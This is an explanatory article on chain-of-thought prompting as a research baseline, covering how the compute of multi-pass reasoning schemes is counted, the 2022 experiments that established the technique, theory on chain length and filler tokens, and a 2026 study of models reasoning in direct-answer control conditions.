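# Chain-of-thought prompting as a baseline: how single-pass and multi-pass reasoning are compared

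## Chain-of-thought prompting, multi-pass schemes and how their cost is counted

Chain-of-thought prompting gets a large language model to write out intermediate reasoning steps before its final answer. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022), by Wei, Wang and colleagues, gave the technique its name, and the paper's experiments made it the usual baseline for work on machine reasoning. Researchers have since proposed many multi-pass schemes, which call a model several times on one question so that it can split the problem up, explore alternatives, criticise its own draft or debate with copies of itself. These schemes are compared against single-pass reasoning, in which the model produces one continuous chain of thought and one answer in a single call.

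A scheme that makes seven calls does more computation than one that makes a single call, so if it scores higher, the gain may come from how the calls are arranged or simply from the extra computation. Telling these apart requires measuring how much computation each method used, and the several ways of doing so can give very different results.

### How a model produces text

Language models read and write tokens, which are word pieces. A short common word is often one token, and a long or rare word is often several. The text a user supplies is the prompt. The context window is the largest number of tokens a model can take into account at once, including both the prompt and whatever the model has written so far.

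A language model writes by scoring every token in its vocabulary, turning the scores into probabilities, picking one token, adding it to the text and repeating. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, so the same prompt should give the same output each time. The alternative is to draw a token at random according to the probabilities, with a setting called temperature controlling how strongly the draw favours high-scoring tokens. The probability of a token with score s is proportional to exp(s/τ), where τ is the temperature (Welleck, Bertsch and colleagues, 2024, *From Decoding to Meta-Generation*). If two tokens have scores of 2 and 1, the first is about 7.4 times as likely as the second at τ = 0.5, about 2.7 times at τ = 1 and about 1.6 times at τ = 2. As τ approaches zero, sampling becomes greedy decoding. Greedy decoding does not guarantee the most probable text overall,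 since a likely first token can lead into an unlikely sentence.

### One word problem, three prompts

Wei and colleagues show the difference a prompt can make with this problem: a cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 for lunch and buys 6 more, so how many does it have? In the first version, the prompt begins with another problem, about a man who has 5 tennis balls and buys two cans of three, followed by only the answer, 11. The model copies this format and gives a direct answer, one without written reasoning, of 27, which is wrong.

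The second version changes only the example's answer, which now shows the working: 5 balls to start with, two cans of 3 make 6, and 5 + 6 = 11. The model copies this format too, writes that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and answers 9. This is few-shot chain-of-thought prompting, where "few-shot" means that the prompt includes a handful of solved examples. Wei and colleagues wrote eight by hand and used the same eight for most of their arithmetic tests. They did not retrain the model.

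The working can help because everything the model writes becomes part of the text from which it predicts the next token. When it has to produce the final number, the 3 is already in that text and only one addition remains. Wei and colleagues also point out that a problem with more steps gets a longer chain and therefore more computation.

Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, removed the examples. In zero-shot chain-of-thought prompting, the prompt is just the question followed by "Let's think step by step", placed where the answer would begin, and the model continues with its reasoning. A second call feeds the question and the reasoning back in, followed by a phrase such as "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is", and the model fills in the number. The method takes two calls, but the second only extracts a result that the first has already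 reached, so it is reasonable to class the method as single-pass reasoning. The few-shot version avoids the extra call because its examples show the answer format, but somebody has to write those examples for each kind of task, and the model has to process them on every call.

### Self-consistency

A single chain can go wrong at any step. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, proposed running many and taking a vote. The procedure is:

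1. Write an ordinary chain-of-thought prompt.
2. Sample m outputs from it independently, at a temperature above zero so that the chains differ.
3. Discard the reasoning, keep the final answers a₁ … aₘ, and return whichever answer occurs most often.

If five chains for the apple problem end in 9, 9, 27, 9 and 3, the procedure returns 9, the most common answer. A chain that makes two mistakes and reaches 9 by luck counts as much as one with no mistakes. Wang, Wei and colleagues drew 40 chains per question, with temperatures of 0.5 or 0.7 depending on the model. The vote relies on the correct answer appearing more often than any particular wrong one. It also requires a way to tell when two answers are the same, which is easy for a number or a multiple-choice letter and hard for a proof or an essay.

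Self-consistency is technically a multi-pass scheme, since it calls the model m times, but it generates each chain independently and involves almost no design choices. It extends chain-of-thought prompting to any compute budget, so it is the natural second baseline. If an elaborate scheme cannot beat a plain vote that uses the same compute, its added complexity is hard to justify.

### Reasoning models and thinking budgets

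The models discussed so far answer immediately unless the prompt gets them to do otherwise. Developers train reasoning models to write a long chain of thought by default. OpenAI calls the contents of this chain reasoning tokens and says a response may contain anywhere from a few hundred to tens of thousands of them. In *Reasoning best practices*, a guide to its older o-series models, OpenAI tells users that asking such a model to "think step by step" is unnecessary and can sometimes hurt performance.

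These models write a chain of thought whether or not the prompt asks for one, so a chain-of-thought prompt no longer distinguishes one experimental condition from another. Experimenters can still vary the length of the chain. The baseline therefore becomes a thinking budget, and the question is whether several calls do better than one call that may think for as long as all of them together.

Some models don't allow such a budget. Some earlier Claude models accept a token budget for thinking, but the newest ones all reject it, according to Anthropic's *Thinking*, a developer guide current in November 2026. Users choose an effort level instead, and Anthropic's *migration guide* warns that effort is not a thinking budget and that the old setting has no direct replacement. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2 also reject a request to switch thinking off, while Claude Haiku 5.5 accepts one except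 at the two highest effort levels. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra likewise rejects an effort level of "none", so there is no official way to get a direct answer from it for comparison.

The only strict limit is a cap on total output, including both thinking and the answer. OpenAI notes that a model can hit this cap while still reasoning, in which case the user pays but may get no visible answer. It suggests leaving room for at least 25,000 tokens at first. Experimenters can therefore cap spending in advance, but they learn the actual amount only afterwards.

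### What the extra calls do

Multi-pass schemes use their additional calls for different purposes, and many use them to break a problem into subproblems. *Towards Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Huang and Chang, 2022) describes least-to-most prompting, in which one call splits a problem into subproblems and later calls solve them in order, each with access to the earlier answers. In successive prompting, the model picks each subproblem only after it has solved the previous one.

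Other schemes, such as Tree of Thoughts, search among possible reasoning steps. The model proposes several next steps and judges in further calls which look promising. The program continues only from those, so a bad first step need not ruin the whole attempt.

In revision schemes, the model writes a draft, critiques it and writes a new draft, repeating for some number of rounds. Self-Refine uses a single model for every step. Reflexion adds a written memory of earlier attempts, which the model can consult in later ones.

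In debate, several copies of a model answer separately, then read one another's answers and answer again, for a fixed number of rounds. *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (Wunderlich, Kaesberg and colleagues, 2026) considers debate alongside a related method called mixture-of-agents, in which a layer of models writes proposals, further layers may revise them, and a final model merges the result. Both are multi-agent systems, in which several model instances with separate contexts exchange messages.

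Finally, in a recursive scheme, a call passes parts of its task, or parts of a document too long for one context window, to new calls of the same model. Each new call may do the same before returning its result to the call that made it.

A single long chain can already do much of what multi-pass schemes do. *SPIRAL* (2026), which proposes a way to train models to use computation well, lists decomposition, checking partial solutions and backtracking among the skills a model should learn to use inside one chain. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) mentions a prompting method that puts demonstrations of a search procedure into an ordinary prompt. Separate calls add control over what each step reads and let some steps run at the same time. Whether these benefits are worthwhile has to be tested, and depends on how much computation the calls use.

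### Six ways to count the cost

Model calls are the easiest thing to count, and the number is usually known before the run begins. Wang, Jain and colleagues (2024) treat it only as a rough proxy in *Reasoning in Token Economies*. A call that returns a one-word verdict counts the same as one that returns three pages of algebra. The amount of computing per request can also vary. OpenAI's "pro" mode does more computing per request than the standard mode, and OpenAI bills for all of it.

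Generated tokens are all the tokens the model writes for a question, including critiques, plans and messages between agents. Welleck and colleagues give formulas for the common schemes in terms of T, the length of one answer. Self-consistency with N chains generates N × T tokens. Revision with R rounds generates T + 2T × R, because the model writes a critique and a new draft in each round. Three rounds therefore take seven calls and generate 7T tokens.

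Total tokens include the input of every call as well as the output. The difference between total and output tokens can be large, since multi-pass schemes keep feeding earlier output back in. A draft counts once when the model writes it and again each time a later call reads it. Debate especially increases the total because the transcript that each agent reads grows with every round. *Rethinking Thinking Tokens* (Madaan, Didolkar and colleagues, 2025) defines the total as the sum of input and output tokens over all calls, including calls whose results the scheme throws away.

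Thinking tokens count only the intermediate reasoning, not the prompt or the final answer. They suit comparisons among reasoning models, where most of the effort goes into the chain. However, outsiders cannot see them. Anthropic returns at most a summary written by a different model, so the length of the visible text does not indicate the length of the reasoning. Experimenters have to rely on the count that the provider reports with each response.

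Money follows from a simple formula, which Wang, Jain and colleagues write as

c = a₁ × (input tokens) + a₂ × (output tokens),

where a₁ and a₂ are the provider's prices per token. If the two prices are equal, money tracks total tokens; the dearer output is, the closer money comes to tracking generated tokens. Providers charge for hidden reasoning as output. An answer on OpenAI's developer forum, under the heading *How are reasoning tokens, cached tokens, input tokens, and output tokens counted*, gives the example of 3,000 reasoning tokens and a 300-token reply, which come to about 3,300 billed output tokens. Discounts complicate matters. Input that the provider has recently processed and stored costs less, although it still takes up room in the context window. And when one request asks for many samples from the same prompt, Wang, Jain and colleagues count the prompt once.

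The last measure is waiting time, which depends on which calls can overlap. Independent chains can run in parallel, so the user waits for the longest one, but a critique cannot start until the draft exists. Madaan and colleagues approximate waiting time by counting only the tokens along the path of calls that leads to the final answer, and they report this figure separately from the total. This approximation ignores one difference between tokens. A model normally takes less time to read a token than to write one, because it reads a prompt in bulk but writes its output token by token. Wunderlich and colleagues instead estimate running time from the time spent on arithmetic and the time spent moving the model's weights from memory to the processor.

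### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, two methods are used on a 200-token question. Self-consistency samples five chains of 700 tokens each. Revision writes a draft, then goes through three rounds of critique and redrafting, which makes seven calls that generate 500 tokens each. Both methods generate 3,500 tokens, so they are equal on that measure.

Each of the five chains reads only the question, so together they use 1,000 input tokens and 4,500 tokens in total. In the revision scheme, the first call reads the 200-token question. Each critique reads the question and the current draft (700 tokens), and each new draft reads the question, the old draft and the critique (1,200 tokens). The first call and three rounds of revision use 5,900 input tokens and 9,400 tokens in total.

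Suppose that input costs $1 per million tokens and output $5, and that the model writes 100 tokens a second and takes negligible time to read its input. The last column of the table shows how many 700-token chains self-consistency could sample if the experimenter matched the two methods on that row's measure.

| Measure | Five chains | Seven-call revision | Chains at a matched budget |
|---|---|---|---|
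| Calls | 5 | 7 | 7 |
| Generated tokens | 3,500 | 3,500 | 5 |
| Total tokens | 4,500 | 9,400 | 10 |
| Money | 1.85 cents | 2.34 cents | 6 |
| Waiting time | 7 seconds | 35 seconds | as many as the hardware can run at once |

"The same budget" can mean five chains or ten, depending on how cost is counted, and a vote among ten may well score differently from a vote among five. The choice of measure can therefore decide which method looks better. No measure is wrong in general, because someone paying for hardware cares about something close to total tokens, while someone with a customer waiting cares about seconds.

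Small design choices also change the figures. If every call in the revision scheme took the full history as input instead of the latest draft, the scheme's input would rise to 11,900 tokens and its total to 15,400, while the number of generated tokens would stay the same. The baseline could run 17 chains with a total of 15,400 tokens.

### What a fair comparison holds equal

Studies neglect the budget more often than any other item. Wunderlich and colleagues complain that methods for improving answers can use orders of magnitude more compute than their rivals, which makes published scores hard to compare. Comparisons should at least match budgets, so that each method is allowed, or actually uses, the same amount of some stated resource. It helps to say which, since a model allowed 10,000 tokens may stop after 2,000. A curve that plots each method's accuracy against its resource use is better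 still, because a method that leads at a small budget can fall behind at a large one.

Single-pass and multi-pass methods should also be compared on the same model, with the same version and, for a reasoning model, the same effort setting. Some schemes don't meet this condition because they use a second model, with its own training, to judge or select answers.

Prompt effort is harder to measure. If a researcher spends weeks refining the prompts for a new scheme but gives the baseline a single stock sentence, the comparison partly measures that extra effort. Wang, Wei and colleagues dealt with this by reusing the hand-written examples of Wei and colleagues, so that only the sampling and the vote differed.

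A fair comparison also gives both methods the same information. Welleck and colleagues distinguish revision that uses feedback from outside the model, such as a compiler's error message, from revision that relies only on the model's own judgment. If the scheme can run code or search the web, the baseline needs the same access. Otherwise, the experiment tests the tool rather than the scheme. The extreme case is oracle feedback, where the experimenter tells a method during its run whether its answer is correct. A method that stops when told its answer is correct can't go on to replace it with a wrong one. In actual use, it would have this advantage only if some outside check existed.

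Scoring needs the same care, because a program usually has to extract the answer from free text. Kojima and colleagues take the first number that appears, so a reply of "probably 375 and 376" is scored as 375. Under this kind of rule, a scheme that ends with a formatting call will lose fewer points than a rambling single chain that reached the same result. Wunderlich and colleagues avoid the problem on multiple-choice questions by ending every method with the same prompt for a final answer and taking the option the model then rates most probable.

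## The 2022 experiments that made chain-of-thought the baseline

Chain-of-thought prompting became the usual baseline because of a simple experiment. Wei and colleagues compared a prompt containing eight worked examples with a control prompt that gave the same questions and only their answers, which was the normal way to prompt a model at the time. Both conditions used the same model and a single call with greedy decoding. They differed in the amount of generated text, because a model that imitates worked examples writes a few sentences before it answers, while a model given the control prompt writes little more than a number.

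### Scores with and without chains

The experiment covered five model families: GPT-3 and Codex from OpenAI, and LaMDA, PaLM and UL2 from Google. The largest model had 540 billion parameters, the numbers that are set during training. The most informative benchmark was GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths word problems that usually take several steps to solve. The table shows the percentage of these problems that selected models solved.

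| Model | Parameters | Direct answer | Chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| LaMDA | 8 billion | 3.2 | 1.6 |
| LaMDA | 137 billion | 6.5 | 14.3 |
| UL2 | 20 billion | 4.1 | 4.4 |
| GPT-3 | 6.7 billion | 4.0 | 2.4 |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 15.6 | 46.9 |
| PaLM | 8 billion | 4.9 | 4.1 |
| PaLM | 62 billion | 9.6 | 29.9 |
| PaLM | 540 billion | 17.9 | 56.9 |
| Codex | not stated | 19.7 | 63.1 |

The best earlier result on GSM8K was 55%, from a GPT-3 model that researchers had trained further on thousands of solved problems and paired with a second model that checked its solutions. PaLM beat that result with eight examples in its prompt.

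Chains mostly lowered the scores of models with fewer than about ten billion parameters, which wrote fluent but illogical reasoning or never arrived at an answer that a program could read. Wei and colleagues estimated that chains begin to help at around 100 billion parameters, but this fits their own figures only loosely, since chains tripled PaLM's score at 62 billion. Later results also contradict this threshold. In *Ceiling of a Task*, He, Fan and colleagues (2026) deleted the chains of open reasoning models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters just before the answer, and accuracy on competition mathematics fell by 52 to 82 percentage points. The old threshold probably had more to do with how developers trained models in 2022 than with size.

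The gain also depended on the problem. PaLM 540B scored 94.1% on one-step problems with or without chain-of-thought prompting, but on MultiArith, a set of multi-step problems, its score rose from 42.2% to 94.7%. With chain-of-thought prompting, GPT-3 dropped from 79.5% to 73.5% on a set of commonsense questions, and the largest LaMDA lost about five points on multiple-choice algebra. On such tasks chain-of-thought is a weaker baseline than direct answering, so a new method can beat it without beating a direct answer.

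Wei and colleagues also read 100 of LaMDA's chains on GSM8K, 50 that led to a correct answer and 50 that led to a wrong one. All but one or two of the chains behind correct answers were sound. Of those behind wrong answers, 46% were nearly right, with a flaw such as an arithmetic slip or a missing step, and the rest showed a misunderstanding of the problem or were incoherent. Arithmetic slips were a minor cause of PaLM's errors, since an external calculator raised its score only from 56.9% to 58.6%.

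### Three altered prompts

A prompt with worked examples gets the model to write down an equation, generate more tokens before answering, and perhaps recall relevant knowledge. Wei and colleagues tested each of these possible explanations for the prompt's benefit separately, using three altered prompts (an ablation study). The figures below are for LaMDA 137B on GSM8K and two easier sets of word problems.

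| Prompt | GSM8K | SVAMP | MAWPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 6.5 | 29.5 | 43.2 |
| Chain of thought | 14.3 | 36.7 | 57.9 |
| Equation only | 5.4 | 35.1 | 50.1 |
| Row of dots | 6.4 | 28.0 | 41.3 |
| Reasoning after the answer | 6.1 | 30.7 | 43.6 |

With the equation-only prompt, the model wrote a formula and then the answer. This recovered much of the gain on the easier sets but none on GSM8K, so the benefit there can't come merely from having an equation to evaluate. One of the paper's examples shows that the difficulty was in turning the words into arithmetic. Mike scores 4 points in the first 20 minutes of a ping-pong session and 25% more in the next 20, and the question asks for his total. When the model went straight to a formula, it wrote (4 + 20 × 0.25) = 6. When it wrote sentences first, it worked out that 25% more than 4 is 5 and got the correct total of 9.

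In the second ablation, the model wrote one dot for each character in the equation that would solve the problem. Longer problems got more dots and so more computation, but the dots carried no information. Accuracy stayed at the level of direct answering. This is evidence against the idea that extra tokens help regardless of their content, but it is limited. The dots matched the length of the equation, which is shorter than a full chain of thought, and nobody had trained LaMDA to use dots.

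The third prompt put the reasoning after the answer, and the score fell back to the direct-answer level. This suggests that worked examples do more than help the model recall relevant knowledge, and that the model needs to write out its steps before it answers. The effect was largest on a toy task of joining the last letters of the words in a name. LaMDA solved 77.5% of these problems with reasoning before the answer, 5.8% with no reasoning and none with reasoning afterwards.

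### Other annotators and other examples

One person wrote the original eight examples, and they could have been a lucky choice, so two other co-authors wrote their own reasoning for the same questions. LaMDA scored 15.5% and 17.6% on GSM8K with their versions, against 14.3% with the original. A deliberately terse version scored 11.1%. Three sets of eight drawn at random from GSM8K's training problems, with solutions written by crowd workers, scored between 12.6% and 12.7%. All of these beat the 6.5% LaMDA scored when the examples gave only answers. Increasing the number of answer-only examples from 8 to 16 didn't close the gap.

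The strength of a chain-of-thought baseline still depended a good deal on the wording of its prompt. The third annotator's prompt beat the original by 3.3 points, a large difference next to a total gain of 7.8. On a task about whether a coin is still heads up after some flips, accuracy ranged from 71.4% to 99.6% depending on who had written the reasoning. Two co-authors could not write a prompt that got a model to reverse a five-item list, but a third wrote one that worked perfectly.

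### One sentence in place of eight examples

Kojima and colleagues showed that chain-of-thought prompting works without examples. On MultiArith, text-davinci-002, a version of GPT-3, solved 17.7% of the problems when asked directly and 78.7% when the prompt added "Let's think step by step". On GSM8K, the same sentence raised its score from 10.4% to 40.7%. PaLM 540B improved by a similar amount on GSM8K, from 12.5% to 43.0%. With eight worked examples, text-davinci-002 did better still, reaching 93.0% on MultiArith and 48.7% on GSM8K. With eight examples that gave only the answers, it reached 33.8% and 15.6%, far lower than with the added sentence alone.

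Kojima and colleagues compared sixteen phrases on MultiArith. Those that encouraged reasoning scored between 45.7% and 78.7%, with the runner-up within 1.4 points of the best and four more within about 8. "Let's think" without "step by step" scored 57.5%. Irrelevant or misleading phrases, such as "Don't think. Just feel.", scored no better than about 19%, close to the 17.7% for no phrase at all. They left open how to find good phrases automatically.

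Their results also show that the wording of a prompt can make a direct-answer baseline look too weak. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, direct answers scored 12.7% and chain-of-thought answers 54.8%. When they changed the phrase that asks for the final answer to a plain "The answer is", direct answers rose to 54.3% and chain-of-thought answers fell to 52.3%. The original 12.7% is far below guessing, so the model had presumably failed to reply in a form that the scoring program could read, and the whole 42-point gain was an artefact of formatting. On the coin-flip task, the same change raised the direct-answer score from 12.8% to 53.8%, but the chain-of-thought score stayed near 90%, so 34 points of the apparent 79-point gain remained.

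### Forty chains and a vote

Self-consistency improved accuracy further by sampling several chains of thought and taking a majority vote on the answer. Wang, Wei and colleagues compared a vote over 40 chains with one greedy chain. On GSM8K, voting raised accuracy from 56.5% to 74.4% for PaLM 540B and from 60.1% to 78.0% for a later Codex model. LaMDA 137B gained about ten points and UL2 about three. Voting also helped with the zero-shot prompt, raising PaLM's accuracy from 43.0% to 69.2%.

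The vote generated roughly 40 times as many tokens as the single chain. Wang, Wei and colleagues list the extra computation as a limitation and suggest starting with 5 or 10 chains, which capture most of the gain. For a fairer comparison, they also gave rival methods as many samples as the vote. Shuffling the order of the examples 40 times and voting over the greedy answers raised LaMDA's accuracy on GSM8K from 17.1% to 19.2%, compared with 27.7% for voting over 40 sampled chains. Picking the single most probable sampled chain helped much less than voting over all of them. So a large part of the improvement came from how the method used its samples.

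The vote also recovered the accuracy that a single chain had lost on some tasks. On RTE, where the model judges whether one sentence follows from another, PaLM scored 84.8% with a direct answer, 79.1% with one chain and 86.3% with the vote. However, PaLM made only one attempt at the direct answer.

The two papers report slightly different baselines. Wei and colleagues report 14.3% on GSM8K for LaMDA 137B with chain-of-thought prompting, while Wang, Wei and colleagues report 17.1% for a model of the same name and size with the same examples. Shuffling the examples moved the first figure by only about 0.4 points, so something else differed between the two set-ups. An improvement of two or three points over a baseline taken from another paper is therefore suspect.

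Newer models have long surpassed all the models in these three papers. PaLM 540B solved 17.9% of grade-school problems when answering directly. In *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* (Greenblatt, 2025), Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45% of a set of fairly easy competition problems, which are harder than grade-school problems, with no written reasoning. But the question behind the dots experiment is still open. It is unclear whether written steps help because of what they contain or because writing them gives the model more time to compute.

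### Why some problems need a long chain

Part of the answer is that a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, passes its input through a fixed number of layers to produce each token. A longer input gives each layer more to process in parallel, but it doesn't add layers. To carry out a longer sequence of steps that each depend on the one before, the model has to write a token, read it back in and go through the layers again.

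He and colleagues turn this into a theorem. They define the ceiling of a task as the best accuracy that any computation of fixed depth can reach on it. If an experimenter replaces a model's chain with something that doesn't depend on the chain's content, such as filler or a copy of the question, accuracy can't exceed the ceiling, however the model was trained. They tested this on a task similar to combining a long series of rotations, where order matters. Small four-layer transformers that wrote down the running result after every item solved all lengths up to 128, but erasing the chain reduced their accuracy to chance. Models trained without a chain could handle only short inputs, and adding layers let them handle somewhat longer ones. The ceiling is unknown for ordinary benchmarks, so the theorem can't predict how much accuracy a given model will lose on them.

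A second result concerns how long the chain must be. Tomlinson, Schnabel and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning about Reasoning*, studied three problems:

- majority: does a string of zeros and ones contain more ones than zeros?
- three-way matching: do any two numbers in a list, added to the last number, give a multiple of some fixed number m?
- reachability: in a network of one-way links, is there a path from one given point to another?

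They proved that each needs a number of reasoning tokens at least proportional to the size of the input, which for reachability is the number of links.

The proof uses a simplified model of a transformer. If the input is split at any point, the model can carry only an *a*-bit summary and the contents of *b* individual tokens across the split to produce the next token, and *a* and *b* stay fixed as the input grows. For majority, the proof compares more than 2^a beginnings with different numbers of ones. The summary can take only 2^a values, so at least two beginnings must share one. If the chain grows more slowly than the input, the beginnings can be padded so that the tokens the model looks up are also identical at every step. The model then writes the same chain and gives the same answer for both. But because the two beginnings contain different numbers of ones, some ending makes the correct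 answers differ, so the model must get one of them wrong.

These bounds are close to the best possible. Tomlinson and colleagues constructed chains for three-way matching whose length is proportional to the input, and their chains for majority came within a logarithmic factor of the bound. The bounds depend on the simplified transformer model, though. Parity, which asks whether a string contains an odd number of ones, needs no chain under this model, but earlier work using a different idealised transformer found that it needs one as long as the input. The model also leaves out tools and retrieval, either of which could do the counting instead.

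Experiments with GPT-5.2 fit the theory. With reasoning switched off, accuracy soon fell to chance as inputs grew from 5 to 101 items, although a model can sometimes reason in its visible answer even when told not to. At every reasoning setting from low to high, accuracy was nearly perfect and the number of reasoning tokens grew roughly linearly with input size. Gemini 2.5 Pro used 8,000 to 9,000 tokens on the largest majority and matching problems, but got only about three-quarters of the large majority problems right. Tomlinson and colleagues then switched off GPT-5.2's internal reasoning and asked for visible chains of a fixed length. On matching and reachability, chains of 50 or 100 words closed only part of the gap, while 200 words were enough at the largest size. On majority, the model often failed because it guessed a total instead of counting one item at a time.

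A fixed token limit will therefore be too low for such problems once the input is large enough. If an experimenter gives every method the same budget, the comparison may be fair on short inputs but leave a single chain with too few tokens on long ones.

### Content against length

In theory, filler can still help a little, because it can make a fixed-depth computation wider, and a model that falls short of the ceiling may use the extra width. In *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) found that filler could match a written chain on certain algorithmic tasks, but only in models specially trained to use it. Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 gained nothing from it on ordinary benchmarks. More recent models do gain. Greenblatt's filler, a string of counting numbers before the answer, raised Claude Opus 4.5 from 45% to 51%. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) tested two open models on questions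 that require adding two recalled facts, and found that fifty dots raised DeepSeek V3 from 21.1% to 24.1% and fifty counting tokens raised Kimi K2 from 27.3% to 35.6%. The filler helped only when it came after the question. The 2022 result that dots do nothing was therefore true of LaMDA but not of every model. The gains are still far smaller than those from a real chain.

Wang and Reid (2026), in *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?*, repeated the dots experiment with better controls. They took correct solutions to GSM8K problems and had a model rewrite each at four levels of detail, from about 19 words to about 285, keeping the same underlying steps. Six models then answered each question after reading one of these texts, which stopped before the final step. A fifth version padded the shortest text with fluent sentences that contained no reasoning, bringing it to about 119 words,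 close to the 139 of the third level.

The 19-word version accounted for most of the gain, raising accuracy by 5 to 73 points over a direct answer. More detail added between 2 points, for a model already at 97%, and 33 points, for Mistral-7B. Padding recovered essentially none of this extra gain. It changed accuracy by −2.5 to +4.9 points relative to the shortest text, and only Mistral improved by a statistically clear margin, recovering about a sixth of its gain from the real 139-word text. At similar length, real reasoning beat padding on all six models, by 2 to 25 points. Replacing one correct step with a wrong one lowered accuracy by 5 to 20 points, further evidence that the models were using the content of the text.

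To address the objection that the models were reading someone else's text, Wang and Reid ran a second test using each model's own chains. They had 25 models each answer the same questions many times, then picked pairs of chains from each model that followed the same plan, with one at least 50% longer than the other. On 500 competition problems, the longer chain made almost no difference (−0.5 points) to the 13 reasoning models that other developers had trained independently. One family, the distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1, gained 1.9 points.

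Without the pairing, longer chains look harmful because a model tends to write more on problems that are hard for it. Comparisons that only plot accuracy against whatever chain length a model produced have this flaw. Where longer chains did better, the additional text contained more checking, such as substituting a result back into the problem. Text that only restated or elaborated on earlier steps made no difference.

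## What counts as answering without reasoning: a 2026 test of 36 models

The gain from chain-of-thought prompting is the difference between a model's score when it reasons step by step and its score when it answers directly, so it depends on both. In the 2022 experiments, the direct answer was usually just a number or a word. Many newer models write out their working even when not asked. If they do this in the direct-answer condition, that score already includes part of the effect the experiment is meant to measure.

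Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026), in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, examined 20 published comparisons and found that only four constrained the direct answer to keep the model from reasoning first. The other 16 asked for the final answer, showed examples with answers alone or only posed the question, which left the model free to reason. Ariel and colleagues liken this to a trial in which the control group also gets the treatment. They then ran an experiment to measure how much it matters.

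### Asking for a direct answer and forcing one

They call the usual control the requested baseline. The prompt asks for the final answer without any working, but nothing restricts the model's reply. In the forced baseline, the experimenter begins the model's reply with the start of the box that holds the final answer. The model has to continue from there, and the program cuts it off after at most 16 tokens, or a few words.

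One competition problem is to find the number that 10 must be multiplied by to give the same result as dividing it by 2/3. When asked for only the answer, one of the Qwen3 models still wrote 84 tokens, starting with the rule about multiplying by the reciprocal, and correctly answered 3/2. In the forced condition, it put 10 × 3/2 in the box, which is the whole calculation instead of the multiplier, so the scorer marked it wrong. With a chain-of-thought prompt, it wrote 218 tokens and answered 3/2. On this question, chain-of-thought is more accurate than the forced baseline but no more accurate than the requested one.

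The main panel had 29 open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral, Phi and Qwen families, with up to 35 billion parameters. Six larger models, the biggest with 675 billion, repeated the experiment, as did Qwen4-Max, a commercial flagship model from Alibaba. The experimenters switched off any built-in reasoning mode. All models answered questions from four benchmarks:

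- GSM8K, the grade-school problems from the 2022 experiments
- MATH-500, competition mathematics, using the 398 problems with numerical answers
- BIG-Bench Hard, a mixture of logic and language tasks
- HotpotQA, whose questions combine facts from several Wikipedia passages

Ariel and colleagues ran HotpotQA only after analysing the other three datasets, so that they could use it to test their findings.

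Small changes in a prompt's format can change a score, so every condition ran under 24 templates drawn at random from a larger bank. The templates differed in wording and layout but not in the question, and each model's gain is an average over them. The conditions used unequal compute by design, with output limits of 3,072 tokens for chain-of-thought, 1,024 for a requested answer and 16 for a forced one. The gain therefore measures the effect of the additional text, not whether the same tokens would help more if arranged differently.

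### How often models reasoned anyway

Ariel and colleagues counted a requested answer as long if it was longer than 16 tokens, and called a model's share of long answers *w*. Across models, *w* averaged 43% on both mathematics benchmarks and 32% on BIG-Bench Hard. On GSM8K, it ranged from 0% to 100%.

A long answer may only restate the question, without any reasoning. A language model therefore checked 2,525 of the answers for reasoning, without seeing which model had written them. It agreed with two human raters about as often as they agreed with each other. At most 1% of short answers contained a step towards the answer. Among long answers the share was 68% on MATH-500, 63% on GSM8K and 44% on BIG-Bench Hard, so *w* is an upper limit on how often a model reasons. *w* was close to the actual rate for Qwen4-Max, the most accurate of the 36 models on both mathematics benchmarks. Qwen4-Max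 gave long answers to 76% of the questions on each, and all 80 of its long answers in the sample contained reasoning.

The wording of the request strongly affected how often models gave long answers. With no instruction about working, they did so on practically every GSM8K question. When the prompt read "Give only the final answer. Do not show any working under any circumstances.", they still did so a third of the time. Across six such requests, accuracy in the forced baseline stayed between 22.8% and 25.1%, while accuracy in the requested baseline rose and fell with *w*, including within every model whose *w* moved appreciably. A researcher can therefore change the measured gain by rewriting one sentence of the control prompt alone.

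How often a model reasons in its reply also depends on the answer format. *Thinking Inertia* (Lei, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested six models with thinking switched off or at its lowest setting, and used another model to judge whether each reply contained an explicit step of inference. About 5% of replies to yes-or-no questions contained one, compared with 46% for multiple-choice questions and nearly 100% for mathematics problems without answer options. Telling the models to answer without any reasoning reduced the last figure only to 62%, and lowered accuracy on those problems by about 15 points. Lei and colleagues also rewrote a set of multiple-choice questions with numerical answers into the other two formats and gave all three versions to one model. It reasoned visibly on 37% of the yes-or-no versions, 87% of the originals and 90% of the open versions, so benchmark difficulty does not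 fully explain the difference.

### Correcting for reasoning in the baseline

On the 398 MATH-500 problems, chain-of-thought prompting raised Qwen4-Max's accuracy by 2.7 points over its requested answers and by 16.0 points over its forced ones. A simple calculation links the two figures. Let C be a model's accuracy with chain-of-thought and F its forced accuracy. Suppose that its long requested answers do as well as chains of thought, and its short ones as well as forced answers. Its requested accuracy is then

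R = w × C + (1 − w) × F,

and its gain over the requested baseline is

C − R = (1 − w) × (C − F).

Ariel and colleagues call this the corrected gain. Qwen4-Max gave long answers to 79% of the problems, so its corrected gain is (1 − 0.79) × 16.0, or about 3.4 points. The measured gain is 2.7, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 3.9, which includes 3.4. Most of the gap between 2.7 and 16.0 therefore comes from reasoning that the model did in the control condition.

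The table gives the model's results on the smaller sample of 100 questions per benchmark, which the other models also answered. Gains are in percentage points.

| Benchmark | Long requested answers | Gain over requested | Gain over forced | Corrected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 76% | 1.4 | 6.1 | 1.5 |
| MATH-500 | 76% | 3.3 | 15.0 | 3.6 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 39% | 8.0 | 16.2 | 9.9 |

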